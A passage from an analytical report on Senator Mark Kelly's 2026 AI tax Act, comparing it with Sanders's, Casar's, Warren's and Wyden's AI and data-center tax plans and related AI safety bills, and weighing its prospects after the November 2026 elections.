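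Casar points out that AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers, so much of the counting is done. The law would still have to define what to count, which Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* identifies as the harder problem. The same article reports that OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or exploring new taxes related to automated labor. The first two options would not require a definition of AI use.

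The best argument for changing taxes soon concerns the federal budget. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, which the law taxes more lightly, revenue could shrink while the economy grows. That is a reason to tax capital more, but a charge on each kilobyte is an indirect way to do it.

### Who backed the Act, and where it stands

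The Act drew broader and more specific support than the roadmap had. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomed a "Big Tech tax" that would go directly to workers and communities. Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president, wrote that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause." The mayors of Phoenix and Tucson and the governor of the Gila River Indian Community also endorsed the Act.

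Other supporters said less about the taxes. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, praised the bill for giving working people a say, which was also the theme of the union's 2025 post. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, who now runs the group RAISE US, applauded Senator Mark Kelly's leadership without mentioning who would pay. Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said it was "good to see" policies for both new and mid-career workers. Kelly collected these statements for the bill's introduction, so they don't show what undecided senators think.

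Organized opposition seems to have been quiet, most likely because the bill posed little immediate threat to anyone. It had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, not even Democrats who favor taxing AI. Targeted News Service reported that the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to members of Congress, had analyzed the bill by October 13, but such an analysis does not bring a bill closer to a vote.

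The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so senators would normally have to add Kelly's taxes to a tax bill that the House had already passed. The Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it has become law. Kelly would then have to reintroduce it and would do well to find co-sponsors first.

### Data centers and their neighbors

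In the spring of 2026, Kelly previewed a separate bill on data centers, which covers part of the infrastructure chapter. His *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation* describes the bill as building on the roadmap. Under the bill, developers would meet with communities at the start of a project to discuss its effects on energy, water and jobs, then commit to benefits such as local hiring, paying for infrastructure and keeping utility rates low. The agreements would be enforceable, with public input and clear timelines. It is unclear whether Kelly has introduced the bill.

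A local agreement can make a company pay for the burden it puts on the grid, and a town may well get a better result from a contract than from a federal program. Unlike the fund, however, a local agreement would do little for a neighboring county that shares the same power lines but has no data center to bargain with.

A developer also cannot guarantee low rates by itself, since state regulators usually approve what utilities charge, but it can promise to pay for the equipment its project needs. The terms a small town got would depend largely on whether it had the lawyers and engineers to negotiate with one of the world's largest companies. Money from the fund could have helped pay for them.

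### The parts that attracted Republicans

Kelly found Republican partners for the roadmap's proposal to collect better data on jobs. On June 10, 2026, he introduced the AI DATA Act with Todd Young and Jim Banks, both of Indiana (Senator Todd Young, *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, 2026). Young had written the 2024 Senate roadmap with three other senators.

The bill would authorize and modernize federal surveys of the labor market. According to Senator Mark Kelly, it would require the Census Bureau to ask businesses every quarter for 10 years how they use AI and how it affects their workers. The Labor and Commerce departments would also publish an annual report. The surveys and report fall short of the real-time reporting that the roadmap called for. Critics of Kelly's fund say there is no sign yet of mass displacement, and regular surveys could give both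 sides of the argument over taxes better evidence.

Young also joined Kelly on the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the National Security Agency to prepare for attempts by foreign adversaries to steal or exploit advanced American AI systems. Kelly's announcement, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, says the bill stems from the roadmap. It is a narrow measure to protect AI companies' technology, whereas the roadmap's chapter on public trust was mainly about protecting people from AI.

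Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a letter supporting the AFL-CIO's principles for AI. The AFL-CIO commended both men for putting working people first. The letter shows that a few Republicans will back unions' general aims on AI, but it doesn't commit Fitzpatrick or anyone else to a tax or new bargaining rights.

Republicans joined Kelly on measures that cost relatively little and imposed no taxes. This suggests that the Act's lack of co-sponsors had more to do with its taxes than with Kelly himself, but it does not explain why no Democrat signed on either.

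### Safety after the roadmap

Kelly became more outspoken on safety in 2026. In May, President Trump abandoned an executive order that would reportedly have created a voluntary process for agencies to evaluate some frontier AI systems before release. In an essay excerpted in his *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, Kelly blamed pressure from technology executives. He wrote that the voluntary process would not have gone "nearly far enough" and, drawing on his years in the Navy and at NASA, argued that "you test" when the stakes are high.

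This was firmer than his position in the roadmap, which offered red-teaming before release as "one approach." His new position implies that some testing should be mandatory, though the published excerpts do not say which models it should cover or who should be able to block a release. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an order the following month that let companies choose whether to give the government oversight of their advanced models. That order would also be too weak by Kelly's standard.

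On September 22, Kelly called for urgent action on AI in a Senate floor speech. "The alarms are sounding," he said, as quoted by Targeted News Service, and he told senators that no one else was coming to the rescue. He criticized Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson for not taking AI's potential dangers seriously, according to Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026).

The speech also announced the Act. Its main provisions would tax the companies and support workers, but would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a local news report, is therefore misleading when it presents the Act as new AI regulation.

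## Other Democratic plans, and whether the party moved toward Kelly's

Four prominent lawmakers on the Democratic side had proposed their own taxes on AI before Kelly introduced his Act. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants the public to own half of the industry. Greg Casar would tax AI use to pay for public jobs. Ron Wyden of Oregon and Elizabeth Warren would tax data centers.

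### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's bill, from June 2026, is the most radical of these plans. AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving half of their equity to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax covers any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it much more narrowly, as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company like Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest of the company, which seems far too short when its search engine already relies on AI.

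A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission could use its votes to block company decisions it thought would hurt the public.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Private shareholders, who would own the other half, would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The first payments could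 therefore be much smaller than $1,000, or arrive years later.

### A tax that rises with unemployment

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent. A company would owe more under the token measure only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave away much of its service and the law still assigned that service a price. Most companies would probably pay the 3 percent on revenue, the rate Dario Amodei had suggested.

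The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, a new Labor Department agency modeled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Kelly's Act relies more on unemployment benefits and paths into existing careers. Casar's plan would be more useful if AI left too few jobs for people to move into.

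Tying the rate to unemployment partly addresses the concerns of critics who want to wait for evidence of mass job losses. But as with Kelly's benefits, AI companies would also pay for layoffs in an ordinary recession.

Casar would also tax companies that run free models on their own machines if they use those models to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to work out why a company had cut jobs, which is often hard to prove.

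### Taxes on data centers

Warren's plan is an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, though she did not propose a rate. In an op-ed her office reprinted as *Warren for TIME* (2026), she wrote that AI revenue could help pay for universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance.

A House bill from Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would tax data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At that rate, repaying the $30 billion advance in Kelly's Act would take about 17 years. An energy tax of that size would pay for very little of Warren's list, but she also calls for a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains.

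Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would first end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the immediate write-off of their full equipment costs. He would then tax data center operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate," according to the committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). A company that runs its own AI in its own data center could otherwise avoid this tax because it has no receipts from the data center. For the biggest operators and customers, Wyden's staff would set a minimum for taxable receipts, based on the data center's costs plus a typical profit margin for the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on that minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

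The staff paper does not specify how the money would be used, although Wyden thinks helping people harmed by AI should be a priority. An aide told Roll Call in June that Wyden was interested in a wage-security program for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The program resembles the half of Kelly's fund meant for workers.

Ending the tax breaks has some support on the right. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who would start by "nixing all the subsidies" for data centers. Tax Foundation analysts oppose ending the write-off, which they think all businesses should get. They also warn that Wyden's plan could push data centers overseas. Wyden's staff concede that foreign data centers serving American customers need more thought.

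### How the five plans differ

| Plan | What it taxes | Who pays | Where the money goes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and excess profits | The largest technology companies | Unemployment benefits, career programs and small businesses | A council of AI experts, including some from labor and universities |
| Sanders | Half of a company's shares, once | Companies with $200 million or more in annual AI sales | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing | A seven-member commission |
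| Casar | Token value or AI revenue | Large AI companies | Public jobs | A new agency in the Labor Department |
| Warren | Data centers' energy use | Data center companies | Health care, education, jobs and unemployment insurance | Not specified |
| Wyden | Data center receipts, with fewer tax breaks | Data center operators | Undecided, with displaced workers a priority | Not specified |

Kelly's and Casar's plans are the most alike, since both would tax AI use and reserve the money for workers. Kelly's fund would have three revenue sources, so it would depend less on any one of them. Casar's plan has the advantage of published rates.

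In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object to the whole approach. They argue that a tax on AI can slow its adoption or raise a lot of money, but can't do much of both, because discouraging AI use leaves less to tax. This is a particular problem for Casar, who wants both. A tax on true windfall profits would avoid the conflict, but Gordon and Patel think it could be years before one raises significant revenue.

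They would rather raise taxes on all capital income, since most of the gains from AI are likely to go to owners of capital. The argument is persuasive on revenue grounds, and it applies least to Warren, who wants to do both. But a dedicated fund is meant to guarantee displaced workers some of the money, which a general tax increase would not do.

### Rules for the models themselves

Democrats also tried to regulate AI directly, often with Republican partners. Within two weeks of Kelly's roadmap, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through federal testing before release. Dick Durbin of Illinois and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over harmful products. Kelly's safety chapter had mostly left testing and liability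 as suggestions and questions.

In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Sanders and Casar went further on September 23, the day before Kelly introduced his Act. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government had rigorous testing and oversight in place, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a federal agency to oversee advanced systems.

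Senate negotiators were working on a less drastic draft that month. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

Kelly did not help introduce these bills, though senators can add their names later. His own proposals for AI products are narrower. He and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a bill that would require chatbot and voice assistant companies to make clear disclosures, protect sensitive conversations and stop using deceptive designs, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*.

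### Did Democrats turn from regulation to redistribution?

The Reason Foundation suggested in its commentary on the roadmap that Democrats might be moving from restricting AI models toward taxing the industry. It cited the party's recent defeats as a possible cause. Colorado had delayed its AI law until June 2026, and a federal judge had blocked a California law against election deepfakes. The foundation cautioned that details were scant and that Democrats' priorities could change once they regained power.

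The claim describes Kelly's roadmap fairly well, but not what the party did next. Sanders and Casar each sponsored both a large tax and a ban on superintelligence. In her op-ed calling for a tax on AI, Warren also wrote that policymakers "undoubtedly need to regulate AI." By June 2026 a growing number of Democrats were introducing bills to regulate AI, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). Kelly himself had come to favor stronger testing than his roadmap proposed.

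The two approaches also overlap more than the foundation's contrast implies. Sanders's fund would redistribute wealth, but its voting shares would give the government more power over AI companies than most safety bills would. Democrats added taxes to their demands for regulation.

### Signs of Kelly's influence

Kelly has offered his roadmap as a possible starting point for the Senate's work on AI regulation, MeriTalk reported, but there is little sign that his colleagues used it as one. The summary of Sanders's bill says that public ownership is "not an original idea," but it credits the idea to OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk. Casar's announcement, Warren's op-ed and Wyden's staff paper do not mention Kelly.

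In August 2026, NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* described roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches. It included one from Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other senator, but left out Kelly's. Kelly had not yet turned his fund into a bill, but Warren and Wyden had no bills either.

The Act's lack of co-sponsors is weaker evidence, because Roll Call found in September that Sanders's bill had none either. Senators seem to have preferred writing their own plans to joining someone else's.

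The basic ideas were also public well before September 2025. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that replace workers. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an annual tax on large companies, payable in shares, to fund payments to all citizens, which is much closer to Sanders's plan than to anything in Kelly's roadmap. Amodei suggested a tax of his own a few months before Kelly published the roadmap.

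The plan most likely to have drawn on Kelly's came from Mallory McMorrow, a state senator who ran for the U.S. Senate in Michigan. She proposed a token tax on commercial AI use to fund apprenticeships. Her proposal resembles Kelly's fund, but that does not show where she got the idea. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the seat, had campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

Kelly may have moved toward other Democrats on one point, a tax on AI use. His roadmap did not list one among its possible sources of revenue. Casar was publicly calling for a token tax by June 2026, and Kelly's Act included a tax on AI use in September. Both men also had the support of Randi Weingarten and Gene Sperling, who helped Casar announce his bill in August and endorsed Kelly's the following month.

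Public opinion probably did more than the roadmap to make AI taxes popular with Democrats. Ramzanali, who has also endorsed Casar's jobs program, cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to help workers, though that wording encourages agreement. Even more of them, 85 percent, supported large retraining and apprenticeship programs, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Kelly's emphasis on training was therefore good politics, whether or not other Democrats got it from him.

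In the June poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI would eliminate jobs, although employers attributed only a small share of their cuts to it. A report cited by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) counted 54,694 job losses in 2025 with AI named as a factor, about 5 percent of the 1.1 million cuts that employers announced. Data centers gave Democrats a more immediate reason to act. NOTUS cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in 10 Americans opposed having a data center built near them.

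### After the November elections

In September 2026, Roll Call wrote that Democrats had "yet to coalesce around a single plan" on AI safety or AI's economic effects. They still have several plans, but they won both chambers of Congress in November and will be able to bring those plans to a vote when they take control in January 2027. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) reports that they gained seven Senate seats, which gives them at least 54 of the 100.

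Democrats' first priorities are closer to the infrastructure and safety chapters of Kelly's roadmap than to his fund. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become majority leader again, wants to protect consumers from higher energy costs from data centers. Other Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The report does not mention an AI tax. Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the new members arrive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

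A tax has one procedural advantage over these bills because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most legislation needs 60 votes. Wyden would normally become chair of the Finance Committee, which writes tax law, so his data center tax starts in a better position than Kelly's three taxes. Kelly's best opening may be the question of how to spend the money, which Wyden has not answered.

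President Trump could veto any of these measures, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, but he has been friendlier to sharing the wealth it creates. In June he told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public.
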